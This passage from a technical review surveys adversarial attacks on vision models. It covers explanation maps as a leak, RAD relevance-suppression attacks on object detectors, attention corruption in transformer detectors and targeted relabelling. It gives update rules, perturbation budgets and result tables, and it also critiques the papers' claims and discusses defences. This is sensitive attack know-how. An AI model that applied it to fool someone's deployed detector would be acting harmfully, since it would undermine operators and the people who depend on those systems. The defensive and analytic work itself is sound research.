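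However, a map the attacker derives is less useful than one the service returns. A map built from queries contains only what those queries revealed, and the queries use up the attacker's budget. A surrogate's map describes the surrogate and may be wrong about the victim. Closing the endpoint therefore removes information, even if it doesn't end the attacks. The best measure of what the endpoint leaks is the difference in the same attacker's success with and without the explanation, under the same query budget and with everything else unchanged. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to report this difference.

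### Do deployed services return such maps?

Attack papers often assume a commercial service that returns explanation maps. *XposedMIA* (2026), for example, models its membership-inference target on platforms from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. According to their documentation, these platforms differ in what they return for images.

Microsoft's service comes closest to the assumption. According to the Azure China edition of *Set up AutoML to train computer vision models*, a deployed image classifier can return an attribution for every colour channel of every pixel on request. At the default size, the attributions form a 3 by 224 by 224 array of 150,528 positive and negative numbers, the same $n$ as in the calculations above. The caller can choose integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM, or XRAI, which groups pixels into regions. The feature is in preview and does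 not cover object detection.

The list leaves out the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which gave Quan and colleagues their best results. It includes integrated gradients, the weakest of the three maps as a search direction. An attacker could try to improve this map because they know the pixel values of their own image. If the baseline is black, dividing each attribution by the pixel's brightness recovers the average gradient along the path. Quan and colleagues did not test this step.

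Google returns less by default. According to Google Cloud's *Configure visualization settings for AutoML image classification*, the response contains the predicted class and a picture with the influential areas marked. For integrated gradients, the default picture outlines regions with positive attributions and omits negative ones. Whoever sets up the model has to enable explanations when deploying it, and can switch the picture to show individual pixels and both positive and negative attributions. Amazon's *Explainability report* contains heatmaps for images in the validation set, so an attacker who read it would not get a heatmap of the image they wanted to alter.

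These tools can therefore return explanations with their answers, at least for classifiers, but it is less clear how often outsiders can get them. Customers use the tools to build their own services, and Azure's example endpoint requires a key. An outside attacker gains the side channel only if the customer passes the maps on to the public or the attacker has an account that can request them.

### Noisy, coarse and withheld explanations

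Adding noise to the map is the simplest defence, but it takes a lot of noise to remove the attacker's advantage. Suppose a map of length 1 has a cosine of 0.3 with the gradient, and the service adds random noise of length $r$. The cosine falls to about $0.3/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. The noise has to be more than 11 times as long as the map to bring the cosine down to 0.026, the value for 100 random directions. The map an honest user sees would then have a cosine of only 0.09 with the real one. If the service draws fresh noise for each request, the attacker can average 100 responses to bring the cosine with the gradient back up to about 0.2.

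Experiments on other attacks also give mixed results. Oksuz and colleagues report that perturbing the maps changed the accuracy of copied models by at most 0.65 percentage points in one test. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) reports more success against attackers who infer a person's sensitive attributes from explanations. It compares noise, synthetic training data and differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single record on the model. In the best case, the risk fell by 49.47% while the model remained useful and its explanations kept their quality. But hiding a person's attribute is a different task from hiding the gradient. Differentially private training protects training records and is not designed to hide the gradient or protect the model. Oksuz and colleagues also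 warn that it can substantially damage both classification and explanations.

UCLA and IBM, the institutions behind Quan and colleagues' study, also produced a defence against gradient estimation itself. DAIS's *Efficient Attacks Using Side-channels*, a project page for a military audience, describes it as a provable method based on differential privacy that reduces the attacker's advantage while keeping explanations faithful. The page gives no figures for the reduction or the faithfulness.

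Coarser maps become less useful to honest users in a more predictable way. Absolute values hide which pixels count against the prediction, and Google recommends looking at those pixels when debugging a model. Region maps such as Grad-CAM may be enough for someone checking that a classifier relied on the animal and not the background, but not for an engineer looking for a fault in a few pixels. Both changes reduce what attackers learn from explanations but don't eliminate it. In the experiments above, attackers who received absolute values still needed fewer queries than without explanations, as did attackers who received Grad-CAM maps and trained a surrogate.

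A service leaks the least information when it withholds explanation maps from most callers, but the disadvantage depends on who loses access. In *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) observe that users and adversaries interact with explanations in similar ways but with opposite intent. A service can't tell them apart from the request alone, so it has to base access on the caller's identity. Pachl and colleagues recommend role-based access, in which only authorised staff see detailed explanations. Limiting the number of requests is less effective, because each explanation reveals more than a label does and an attacker can spread requests over several accounts.

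### What do transparency rules require?

Developers sometimes cite the law as a reason to provide explanations. Pachl and colleagues name two European sources of this duty, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Article 13 of the EU AI Act. Neither requires attribution maps. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it properly, and to come with instructions for doing so. The GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A clear account of the main reasons for a decision would usually serve that purpose better than an attribution map made up of 150,528 signed numbers.

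The AI Act also gives providers a reason to limit explanations. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and secure, and lists inputs designed to make a model err among the threats that providers should address where appropriate. Pachl and colleagues advise developers to decide at the start what each audience needs to know and disclose only that. A provider following this advice could give detailed maps to the deploying organisation's trained staff, a short explanation to the person affected, and only the answer to anyone else who queries the model.

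## How can suppressing a detector's explanation make objects disappear?

In *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) extended their Attack on Attention from classifiers to object detectors. The resulting attack, RAD, was the first to suppress a detector's attribution map, on the theory that the detector will stop detecting an object if the map no longer highlights it. RAD relies on a version of the shared-features hypothesis. Different detectors seem to produce similar maps of the same picture, so suppressing one detector's map should cause errors in the others too. RAD transferred well between the detectors of its time but does less damage to recent ones.

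### Why a classifier's map does not fit a detector

An attribution map explains a single number, but a detector outputs several for each candidate box. The one-stage detector YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidate boxes for a 416 by 416 pixel image, so anyone making a map must choose which output to explain. A map for one box may highlight the pixels used to detect a television but leave out the chair beside it. If an attack suppressed only that map, the detector would still find the chair and might still find the television through another box. RAD therefore needs one map that covers many boxes.

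### A relevance map for several boxes

Chen and colleagues started from a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. For neurons whose activations can't be negative, such as those after a ReLU, the rule is

$$R_n^{(l)} = \sum_m \frac{a_n w_{nm}^+}{\sum_{n'} a_{n'} w_{n'm}^+} \, R_m^{(l+1)}$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$, and $w_{nm}^+$ is its weight to neuron $m$ in the next layer, with negative weights set to zero so that inputs with negative weights receive no relevance. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.09 and two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to it, the first input receives 0.06 and the second 0.03.

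A second rule, for values that may be negative, replaces $a_n w_{nm}^+$ with $z_n w_{nm} - b_n w_{nm}^+ - h_n w_{nm}^-$, where $z_n$ is the value, $b_n$ and $h_n$ are the lowest and highest values it can take, and $w_{nm}^-$ is the negative part of the weight. This expression is never negative because $z_n$ lies between $b_n$ and $h_n$. Under both rules, each neuron passes back all of its relevance, so the pixels' total relevance equals the starting total.

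The starting values determine what the map explains. Chen and colleagues took theirs from SGLRP (softmax gradient layer-wise relevance propagation), a method for classifiers. It gives the target output $t$, with probability $y_t$, a relevance of $y_t(1-y_t)$, and gives every other output $n$ a relevance of $-y_n y_t$. The negative values remove pixels that support other outputs just as much as the target. For a set $T$ of $m$ target outputs, RAD uses

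$$R_n^{(L)} = \begin{cases} y_n(1-y_n) & \text{if } n \in T \\[1ex] -\dfrac{y_n}{m} \displaystyle\sum_{t \in T} y_t & \text{if } n \notin T \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the output layer. Suppose a detector has just four outputs and the attacker targets the first two.

| Output | Probability | Targeted | Calculation | Starting relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
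| 3 | 0.1 | No | −0.1 × (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 | −0.085 |
| 4 | 0.05 | No | −0.05 × (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 | −0.0425 |

The new formula stops the targets from counting against each other. Adding two single-target maps would instead make each target count as an "other output" in the other target's map, so output 1 would start with 0.09 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.63.

In the example, the higher-confidence box starts with less relevance than the other target. The expression $y(1-y)$ is largest at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at probabilities of 0 and 1, so a box with a probability of 0.99 would start with a relevance of 0.0099. Among the boxes RAD chooses for their high confidence, those with the highest confidence therefore contribute least to the map.

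This also makes it unclear what "suppressing" the map means. Starting relevance falls when a probability moves towards 0, which removes the box, but also when it moves from 0.9 towards 1, which makes the detection stronger. Chen and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as the map, $h(x, T)$, which is a grid of numbers that an attacker has to reduce to one number first. The obvious way is to add up the pixels, which gives the starting total, 0.1225 in the example. Raising the first probability from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers this total to about 0.076, so minimising the plain sum would strengthen that detection. The formulas alone therefore don't explain why boxes vanish in the experiments. The attack presumably combines the pixels in another way or departs from the exact sharing rules.

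### How RAD changes the image

RAD repeats four steps on a surrogate detector:

1. Run the detector on the current image and select the 20 boxes with the highest confidence.
2. Assign the starting relevance and propagate it back to the pixels to get the map $h(x, T)$.
3. Compute the gradient of the map with respect to the image, $g(x) = \partial h(x, T) / \partial x$, and average it over dimmed copies of the image.
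4. Move the image against the averaged gradient, then clip every pixel value to within the budget.

The third step requires differentiating through the explanation as well as through the detector.

The number of boxes has little effect. Changing it between 10, 20 and 30 shifted the mAP of each unseen detector by at most 0.4 points. Selecting every box above a confidence threshold worked about equally well.

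The averaging comes from SIM, the attack on classifiers that uses dimmed copies of the image:

$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} g\!\left(\frac{x}{2^i}\right)$$

With $k = 4$, the copies have full, half, quarter and one-eighth brightness. Averaging over them lowered the mAP of the unseen detectors by a further 3.5 to 4.9 points. Chen and colleagues tried two other methods that help attacks transfer between classifiers. Randomly resizing and padding the image made almost no difference, and averaging over shifted copies weakened the attack on most of the detectors.

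The update is

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\left(x^t - \alpha \, \frac{\bar{g}(x^t)}{\lVert \bar{g}(x^t) \rVert_1 / N}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of pixel values. The denominator is the average size of the gradient's entries, so before clipping the average pixel value moves by $\alpha$. Unlike the sign method, this update keeps the differences between pixels. For a gradient of $(4, 1, -1, 0)$ the average size is 1.5, and with $\alpha = 2$ the four values move by about 5.3, 1.3, 1.3 and 0. The sign method would move the first three by 2 each. RAD therefore concentrates its changes where the map responds most.

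### Class, size or position

Each box has a class, a size and a position, and an attacker can suppress the relevance map of any of the three. Chen and colleagues compared all three, using YOLOv3 as the surrogate. They tested on the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 types of labelled object. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 16 out of 255 and ran ten steps with $\alpha = 2$. The table gives the mAP of each detector. The noise column is a control in which they resized the images and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 9. Only the last two columns include scale averaging.

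| Detector | Clean | Noise | Size | Position | Class | Class, averaged | Fall from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 33.4 | 31.4 | 14.7 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 97.9% |
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 26.0 | 22.8 | 18.1 | 14.6 | 50.2% |
| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.4 | 19.9 | 16.3 | 57.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 32.5 | 28.1 | 20.5 | 17.0 | 58.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 35.6 | 31.7 | 24.3 | 20.4 | 51.5% |
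| Cascade R-CNN | 42.5 | 34.3 | 35.4 | 30.8 | 22.6 | 19.1 | 55.1% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 45.7 | 37.5 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 26.4 | 22.3 | 51.2% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 35.9 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 49.3% |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 35.0 | 35.1% |

Suppressing the class relevance worked best on every detector. Suppressing the size relevance more than halved YOLOv3's mAP, but the effect barely transferred to the eight unseen detectors, seven of which were damaged less by it than by the noise.

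Chen and colleagues suggest that class relevance transfers best because most detectors contain a network first trained as a classifier. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) helps explain why using the other outputs works at all. The class and box outputs share most of the network, and Zhang and Wang found that attacking either one also harmed the other, even before non-maximum suppression. But the gradients for the two tasks only partly agreed, so the attacks are not interchangeable. The comparison may also favour class relevance simply because the formula for starting relevance is written for probabilities, and the width of a box is not a probability.

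The ranking may not apply to other kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues also tested attacks that act directly on the predictions, and found that shrinking the original boxes transferred better to all eight unseen detectors than lowering their class confidence did. The best of these direct attacks was DAG (Dense Adversary Generation), which attacks the class probabilities of 3,000 boxes.

### Does the attack halve the accuracy of all eight detectors?

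*Relevance Attack on Detectors* states in its abstract that the attack more than halves mAP on all eight unseen architectures, but none of the tabulated results support this. The closest is the setting above with YOLOv3 as the surrogate, class relevance and scale averaging, which more than halves mAP on six of the eight. Hybrid Task Cascade's mAP falls to 23.8, just above the halfway mark of 23.45, and EfficientDet's falls only from 53.9 to 35.0. The paper's introduction describes the attack as "nearly halving" mAP, which is closer to the results.

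Other surrogates did worse. Perturbations built on RetinaNet more than halved the mAP of only one unseen detector, YOLOv3, and those built on Mask R-CNN didn't halve the mAP of any. Transfer therefore depends heavily on the surrogate, which casts some doubt on the idea that all detectors share the same map. Chen and colleagues support that idea mainly with pictures of similar-looking maps, such as those of three detectors for a stop sign. The maps of the unseen detectors also change under attack, but this is weak evidence about what makes the objects disappear. RAD computes a map from the detector's output probabilities, so any attack that removes an object will change its map.

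The result also depends on how closely a box has to fit the object. The mAP above averages over several IoU thresholds. If a box needs an IoU of only 0.5 to count as correct, the attack more than halves the score of three of the eight unseen detectors. At 0.75, it more than halves the score of seven, all except EfficientDet. So part of the damage is badly placed boxes around objects the detector still finds.

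Individual images show other errors too. In one example, a perturbation built on Mask R-CNN made five other detectors miss a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse, and four of them also reported a bed that wasn't there. RAD is untargeted, so the attacker doesn't control which error occurs.

RAD beat DAG by 5.6 to 7.2 points on the unseen detectors. Without scale averaging, its lead would have been 0.7 to 3.0 points. Chen and colleagues changed DAG's update to one like RAD's but don't make clear whether this included the averaging. If it didn't, more than half of RAD's lead comes from scale averaging, which doesn't depend on relevance maps.

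### Adversarial Objects in Context

Chen and colleagues used RAD to create Adversarial Objects in Context (AOCO), which they describe as the first adversarial dataset for object detection and instance segmentation, which marks each object's exact outline instead of a box. AOCO has 10,000 images, with two versions of each of the 5,000 COCO validation images. They made one version using YOLOv3 for detection and the other using Mask R-CNN for segmentation. The root-mean-square change to a pixel value is about 6.5 in the detection images and 6.6 in the segmentation images, well below the cap of 16.

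A developer can run a detector on AOCO and compare its mAP with the score on the original images, without implementing an attack. The test covers only perturbations that transfer from one surrogate, so a detector that does well on AOCO may still fail against an attack built on the detector itself. Chen and colleagues also suggest using the images for adversarial training, but a developer who trains on them can no longer treat the COCO validation images as unseen test data.

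Perturbations built on Mask R-CNN lowered Cascade Mask R-CNN's segmentation mAP from 39.4 to 11.1, but its detection mAP only from 45.7 to 33.1. These results are hard to reconcile because the same network produces both the outlines and the boxes, and the two scores are only about six points apart on clean images. The perturbations may have damaged the outlines much more than the boxes, or the two experiments may have used different settings.

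### Relevance suppression on newer detectors

EfficientDet, the detector that RAD damaged least, was among the newest in the 2020 tests. Later results suggest that the attack has weakened further, though few researchers have rerun it. Nguyen and colleagues left RAD out of their experiments, which excluded attacks with outdated code or unclear set-up instructions. They point out that RAD's cap of 16 is larger than the typical 10. They tested a different transfer attack on 26 unseen detectors and found that it did less damage to recent designs. RTMDet lost less than 10% of its mAP, as did GLIP and Grounding DINO, which learned from text as well as images.

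Transformer-based detectors are a harder test because they work differently from the detectors RAD was designed for. DETR (Detection Transformer) turns the image into a grid of features. An encoder updates each location with information from the others, and a decoder uses the result to output the boxes. DINO is a more accurate successor. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) lists results for RAD on both, taken from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025), which introduced a learned attention attack. RAD lowered DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 27.2 (a 35% fall) and that of a large DINO model from 56.8 to 47.2 (a 17% fall), with about the same pixel cap and number of steps as in the original tests.

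Among transfer attacks, RAD still did slightly better than DAG, which left DETR at 28.6 and DINO at 50.7 after 50 steps. But in *Gradient-guided hierarchical feature attack for object detector*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced an attack on the surrogate's internal features that left the two detectors at 12.7 and 42.3, also after 50 steps. Suppressing the relevance map is therefore no longer the strongest way to attack an unseen detector, even among methods that need only a surrogate.

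Part of the difficulty is the difference in architecture. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) found that perturbations transferred well between versions of DETR but poorly from DETR to Faster R-CNN. RAD's results suggest that transfer is also difficult in the other direction.

*Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention* (2022) suppresses a different kind of map. It adapts Grad-CAM to detectors and averages the maps over transformed copies of the image to remove noise specific to one model. The attack then lowers the averaged map's values on the object and raises them on the background. Nazeri and colleagues note that its targets included a transformer, Deformable DETR, but only through transfer of attacks developed on other models.

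### Corrupting a transformer's own attention

Transformers also have internal attention maps, which an attacker can corrupt directly. In DETR's encoder, location $t$ gathers information from locations $s$ as a weighted average $\sum_s A_{ts} v_s$, where $v_s$ is the information at $s$ and the attention weights $A_{ts}$ are positive and sum to one over $s$. People often display these weights as an explanation of the model, but they are also part of its computation, so changing them changes the decoder's input. By contrast, an analyst computes a relevance map after the prediction, and the detector never uses it.

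Nazeri and colleagues observed that ordinary attacks on DETR's predictions also distort its attention maps. Jayasundara and colleagues made this distortion the goal. Their attack runs the detector on the clean image, finds the locations inside boxes predicted with confidence above 0.5, and sets a corrupted target for the attention at each one. It then uses PGD to bring the attention close to these targets, with no loss on the boxes or classes. The attack matches the logits, which the softmax turns into attention weights, because matching the weights themselves was much less effective.

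They tried four kinds of target. The table shows what each would do to a location whose attention logits for four other locations are 3, 2, 1 and 0. It also gives the mAP that each target produced on the two detectors. The attack ran for ten steps with a cap of 8 out of 255, half of RAD's.

| Target | Example attention weights | DETR mAP | DINO mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
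| Spread attention evenly | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Reverse the ranking | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Move the peak to the least-attended location | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.87 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Shuffle the weights | 0.09, 0.64, 0.03, 0.24 | 2.58 | 9.22 |
| Random noise under the same cap | – | 39.9 | 56.2 |

All four targets nearly destroyed detection on DETR, including those that keep attention concentrated but in the wrong places. An attacker therefore only needs to stop the encoder from gathering the right information, even if the attention map doesn't fade. The attack also works on DINO, whose encoder uses only a few sampled points for each location instead of the whole image. Earlier attacks on attention used a visible patch to draw every location's attention to one place, which is much harder when each location samples different points.

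These figures can't be compared directly with RAD's because the attack on attention has white-box access to its target detector. Its transfer results are a closer comparison. Perturbations built on DETR lowered a smaller DINO model from 49.2 to 12.19 mAP, and perturbations built on that model lowered DETR from 42.1 to 12.35. The learned attention attack reached 17.81 and 13.20 in the same tests. Both detectors have attention-based encoders and extract features with the same type of convolutional network, so the attack may transfer less well to detectors that differ more from the one used to build the perturbations.

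## How does task-specific importance steer a targeted attack on a detector?

A relabelling attack makes a detector assign an object a wrong class chosen by the attacker while its box stays almost unchanged. This is difficult because a detector usually produces many candidate boxes for the same object, and any that keeps the old label may still reach the final output. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Specific Importance-Awareness Matters*, scored each candidate by how much it matters for this goal, and used the scores to decide which candidates to attack and how much weight to give each. The scores apply to the detector's predictions, not to pixels, so they aren't an attribution map in the usual sense, though they do a similar job.

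### What counts as success

In a relabelling attack, the attacker specifies the detector's whole output, whereas RAD's attacker can't choose which error the detector makes. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, take the list of objects that the detector finds in the clean image, change one object's class but keep its box, and run targeted PGD towards the edited list. For relabelling, they use only the class part of the detector's loss. That part doesn't constrain the box, and Zhang and Wang's experiments showed that attacking a detector's class output also disturbs its boxes.

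Tests of success therefore have to check the box as well as the label. *GLOW* (2024), an attack that accounts for the layout of the whole scene, requires the object to have the target label in a box whose IoU with the true box is above 0.3. This test is loose because a box can shift sideways by just over half its width and still pass. Sun, Cheng and colleagues have the stricter aim of changing the predicted box as little as possible.

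Average precision is a poor measure of targeted relabelling. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) tested TOG, a family of gradient attacks that can remove, invent or relabel objects. The relabelling attacks targeted either the wrong class that the detector scored as most likely for each object or the one it scored as least likely. In one image, the most-likely attack made the detector label a person as a dog and a dog as a cat, while the least-likely attack made it label both as aeroplanes. TOG's targeted attacks cut the average precision of every class almost to zero, but random errors could do the same. The share of attacked objects that the detector finds in the right place and gives the chosen label is more informative.

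### Why one relabelled box is not enough

Suppose a detector has three heavily overlapping boxes for a plane in an aerial photograph, with "plane" scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. On the clean image, non-maximum suppression keeps the first box and deletes the others. An attacker then changes the first box to a "ship" with a score of 0.9. If suppression runs separately for each class, the ship box can't delete a plane box, so the 0.8 box survives and the detector reports a ship and a plane in the same place. If suppression ignores class, the ship box deletes both plane boxes and the attack succeeds.

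With class-by-class suppression, the attacker has to meet two conditions:

- At least one candidate in the right place must score above the reporting threshold for the new class.
- No candidate for the object may stay above that threshold for the old class.

An attacker needs to meet only the second condition to remove an object, or only the first to invent one. Relabelling requires both, and the new detection must appear where the old one was. This is harder with some detectors because they score each class independently, so raising the "ship" score does not by itself lower the "plane" score, and a single box can report both.

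The candidate boxes also change during the attack. As the attacker alters the pixels around an object, a box that was unimportant in the clean image may become the detector's best remaining candidate, so an attacker who looks only at the final boxes will keep finding new ones.

### Earlier ways of choosing candidates

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, trace targeted relabelling to DAG, the attack that RAD was compared with. DAG assigns a wrong label to each of a large set of candidates and raises that label's score. A later method attacks one chosen object and is meant to preserve the labels of the rest, but it needs a large perturbation inside the object's box. TOG works on the detector's output layer and suits both one-stage and two-stage detectors. An extension called CAA adds contextual information and trains on several models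 to improve transfer.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, argue that many attacks don't control which candidates they target. An object with many candidates gets most of the attack, while one with few may escape it. Their method, LGP, selects the same number for every object, taking the five raw predictions that overlap it most and another five with the highest class scores. The second group helps cover partly hidden objects, whose confident boxes may overlap the true box poorly. LGP makes this selection on the clean image, then at every step finds the current predictions that best match the selected ones, so that the attack stays on the same targets.

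LGP is meant to hide objects. It minimises the sum of three losses, averaged or added over the selected candidates with no candidate counting more than another:

- The shape loss pushes each box towards a much smaller or larger size, a tenth of the original width and height on COCO and three times the original on the aerial dataset DOTA.
- The location loss reduces the box's overlap with the object and moves its centre away.
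- The class loss raises the score for "background".

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the choice of candidates separately. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for two white-box targets.

| Predictions attacked | Faster R-CNN, COCO | Oriented R-CNN, DOTA |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 51.0 | 83.3 |
| Final boxes only | 3.2 | 9.8 |
| All raw predictions | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Selected candidates for each object | 1.5 | 4.0 |

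Selecting which candidates to attack helped on both detectors and made the perturbations slightly less visible. But most of the damage on Faster R-CNN did not depend on selection, since attacking all roughly 2,000 raw predictions already reduced mAP to 3.1. The best number of candidates also varies. On RoI Transformer, another aerial detector, choosing 5, 25 or 50 candidates by overlap reduced mAP to 20.8, 16.0 or 9.0 respectively, so five was far too few. These results are for hiding objects. Relabelling may be more sensitive to the choice of candidates, because a badly placed candidate that takes the new label spoils the result.

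The choice of losses made a larger difference. With a simpler limit on the perturbation, attacking the class alone left Faster R-CNN at 10.2. Adding the shape loss lowered this to 4.4, and adding the location loss lowered it to 2.4. An attacker who wants to relabel an object can't use these two losses as they stand, because both are designed to damage the box that the attacker wants to preserve.

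LGP is called controllable because it also steers where the perturbation goes. It penalises changes to the image, with a penalty that is weakest at the centre of each object, grows towards the edges and reaches full strength in the background. Once the attack has hidden an object, LGP lifts that object's limits. The penalty map comes from the positions of the boxes. Like the region in Saliency Attack, it does not come from an explanation of the model under attack. The soft penalty worked far better than a hard mask. When Li, Xu and colleagues allowed changes only inside the objects, Oriented R-CNN's mAP rose from 4.0 to 19.0 under LGP, and from 10.0 to 54.4 under a version of PGD. The attack apparently depends heavily on the background around small aerial objects.

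With the same settings throughout, LGP reduced mAP on sixteen detectors, eight on each dataset. After the attack, mAP ranged from 0.8 to 12.3 on COCO and from 4.0 to 23.1 on DOTA. The attack matched candidates to objects using the true boxes, which a real attacker may not have. Li, Xu and colleagues also report results for two detectors when the attack used the detector's own predictions on the clean images instead, and mAP was even lower for both.

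### Quality and attack cost

Sun, Cheng and colleagues call overlap and confidence task-independent measures of importance. They rank the candidates in the same order whether the attacker wants to hide a plane, turn it into a ship or turn it into a bridge. How hard a candidate is to relabel, however, depends on the target class. If a detector uses the softmax function, the raw score of the old class $y$ exceeds that of the target class $t$ by $\ln(p_y / p_t)$. For a candidate with probabilities of 0.6 for "plane", 0.1 for "ship" and 0.0001 for "bridge", this gap is 1.8 for "ship" and 8.7 for "bridge", so the candidate is much easier to turn into a ship.

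The detector's most confident box is usually well placed, but its label may be the hardest to change. For example, if a candidate has probabilities of 0.99 for "plane" and 0.001 for "ship", "plane" leads by 6.9 in log probability. Li and Shafto found that objects with low predicted confidence were easier to attack, which fits this reasoning, although they perturbed a different object in the image rather than the target. Sun, Zhang and colleagues likewise observe in *Targeted context attack for object detection* that raising the target's class score works poorly when the correct and chosen labels are far apart.

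Sun, Cheng and colleagues define a task-specific importance score that accounts for both the quality of a prediction and how hard it is to attack. The attack uses this score to select candidates, then optimises over them jointly with soft weights, so some candidates count more than others in the loss. They contrast these soft weights with the "hard-weighted" schemes of earlier attacks.

The abstract and the code's documentation describe the score in words and give no formula, and they leave open whether a high cost makes a candidate more or less important. There is a case for each. The following example is an illustration and does not reproduce Sun, Cheng and colleagues' method. Let the quality $q_j$ of candidate $j$ be its IoU with the reported box, and let its cost $m_j$ be the lead of "plane" over "ship". The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the leads,

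$$L = \sum_j w_j \, m_j, \qquad m_j = z_{j,y} - z_{j,t}$$

where $z_{j,c}$ is candidate $j$'s raw score for class $c$ and the weights $w_j$ add up to one. The last two columns show the weights under opposite rules.

| Candidate | Quality $q_j$ | Cost $m_j$ | Equal weights | Favour cheap, $w_j \propto q_j / m_j$ | Favour costly, $w_j \propto q_j m_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
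| B | 0.9 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.8 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Favouring candidates that need little change soon gives the attacker one well-placed ship, because B is easy to change and its box is nearly right. This may be enough if suppression ignores the class and B ends up with the highest score. With class-by-class suppression, the detector would still report a plane from A and C. Repeatedly updating the weights would make this worse, because B's weight grows as its lead shrinks. When B's lead had fallen to 0.5, B would have 82% of the total weight if A and C had not changed. Favouring candidates that need a large change targets the boxes most likely to keep the old label, but the attacker may use up the budget on a box whose label won't change.

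The weights matter only at pixels where brightening raises some candidates' leads and lowers others'. If brightening a pixel reduces every candidate's lead, the sign method brightens it under any positive weights. But suppose brightening a pixel changes the leads of A, B and C at rates of 0.3, −0.4 and −0.1. Equal weights give an average rate of about −0.07, so the attacker brightens it. The rule that favours costly candidates gives about +0.05, so the attacker darkens it.

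### Tests on aerial images

Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested their attack on eleven detectors with two standard collections of aerial and satellite images, DIOR and DOTA. They describe relabelling in such images as a gap in earlier research. Relabelling is hard in aerial images because they contain many small, crowded objects and tolerate little perturbation, as Li, Xu and colleagues note of DOTA. An attacker trying to relabel one ship in a harbour may also disturb its neighbours' candidates. The example command in the released code allows each pixel value to change by at most 16 out of 255, over 20 steps.

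The tests also covered three extensions. One uses random target classes, which should include both easy and hard changes of label. Another attacks detectors that draw rotated boxes, which fit angled ships and planes more closely than upright boxes do. For these detectors, preserving the box presumably also means preserving its angle. The last uses targeted patches, which confine the perturbation to a small area. Four of the five researchers had worked on *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2023), where the patches hid most objects from the detector instead of relabelling them.

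Sun, Cheng and colleagues call the effectiveness of their approach "substantial" and conclude that it generalises better to the three extensions. Their abstract gives no success rates and doesn't separate the effect of selecting candidates from the effect of the soft weights. The ablation of LGP is some independent evidence that selecting candidates helps, but LGP weights its candidates equally, so the ablation is not evidence for soft weighting.

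### Candidate importance and pixel importance

An attribution map starts from one output and scores the pixels or features behind it. The task-specific score compares the outputs themselves and leaves the choice of pixels to the gradient. In the illustrative loss above, treating the weights as fixed during each step, that gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j w_j \left( \nabla_x z_{j,y} - \nabla_x z_{j,t} \right)$$

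Each term in brackets is the gradient used to compute a sensitivity map for one candidate's lead. The candidate weights therefore determine how the attack combines these maps into one direction.

Both kinds of score rank parts of a model's computation by their relevance to a chosen output, and both help an attacker concentrate a limited perturbation. RAD also has to choose candidates, but it selects them and sets their starting relevance using the detector's confidence rather than a target class, so both steps are task-independent in Sun, Cheng and colleagues' sense. RAD then computes a map of the pixels, which their attack doesn't need.

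The candidate score also doesn't explain why the detector reported a plane, though someone who knew the attacker's target could use it to find which of the detector's internal alternatives would be easiest to exploit.

### Inventing an object instead

Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose a targeted feature space attack (TFA) that makes the detector report an additional object, even in an empty part of the image, instead of relabelling an existing one. They argue that relabelling is limited because it requires an object to be present and tends to fail when that object looks very different from the target class.

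TFA requires white-box access and a guide image that contains the target object, such as a dog. It moves the victim image's internal features towards those of the guide. Copying all of the features would also copy the guide's background, so TFA filters them with two sets of weights, which it calls class attention and spatial attention. For feature map $i$ of the guide image, with values $v^g_i$, height $H$ and width $W$, the combined weight is

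$$w_i = \max\!\left( \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{m,n} \frac{\partial y^t}{\partial v^g_{imn}},\; 0 \right) \times \max(v^g_i, 0)$$

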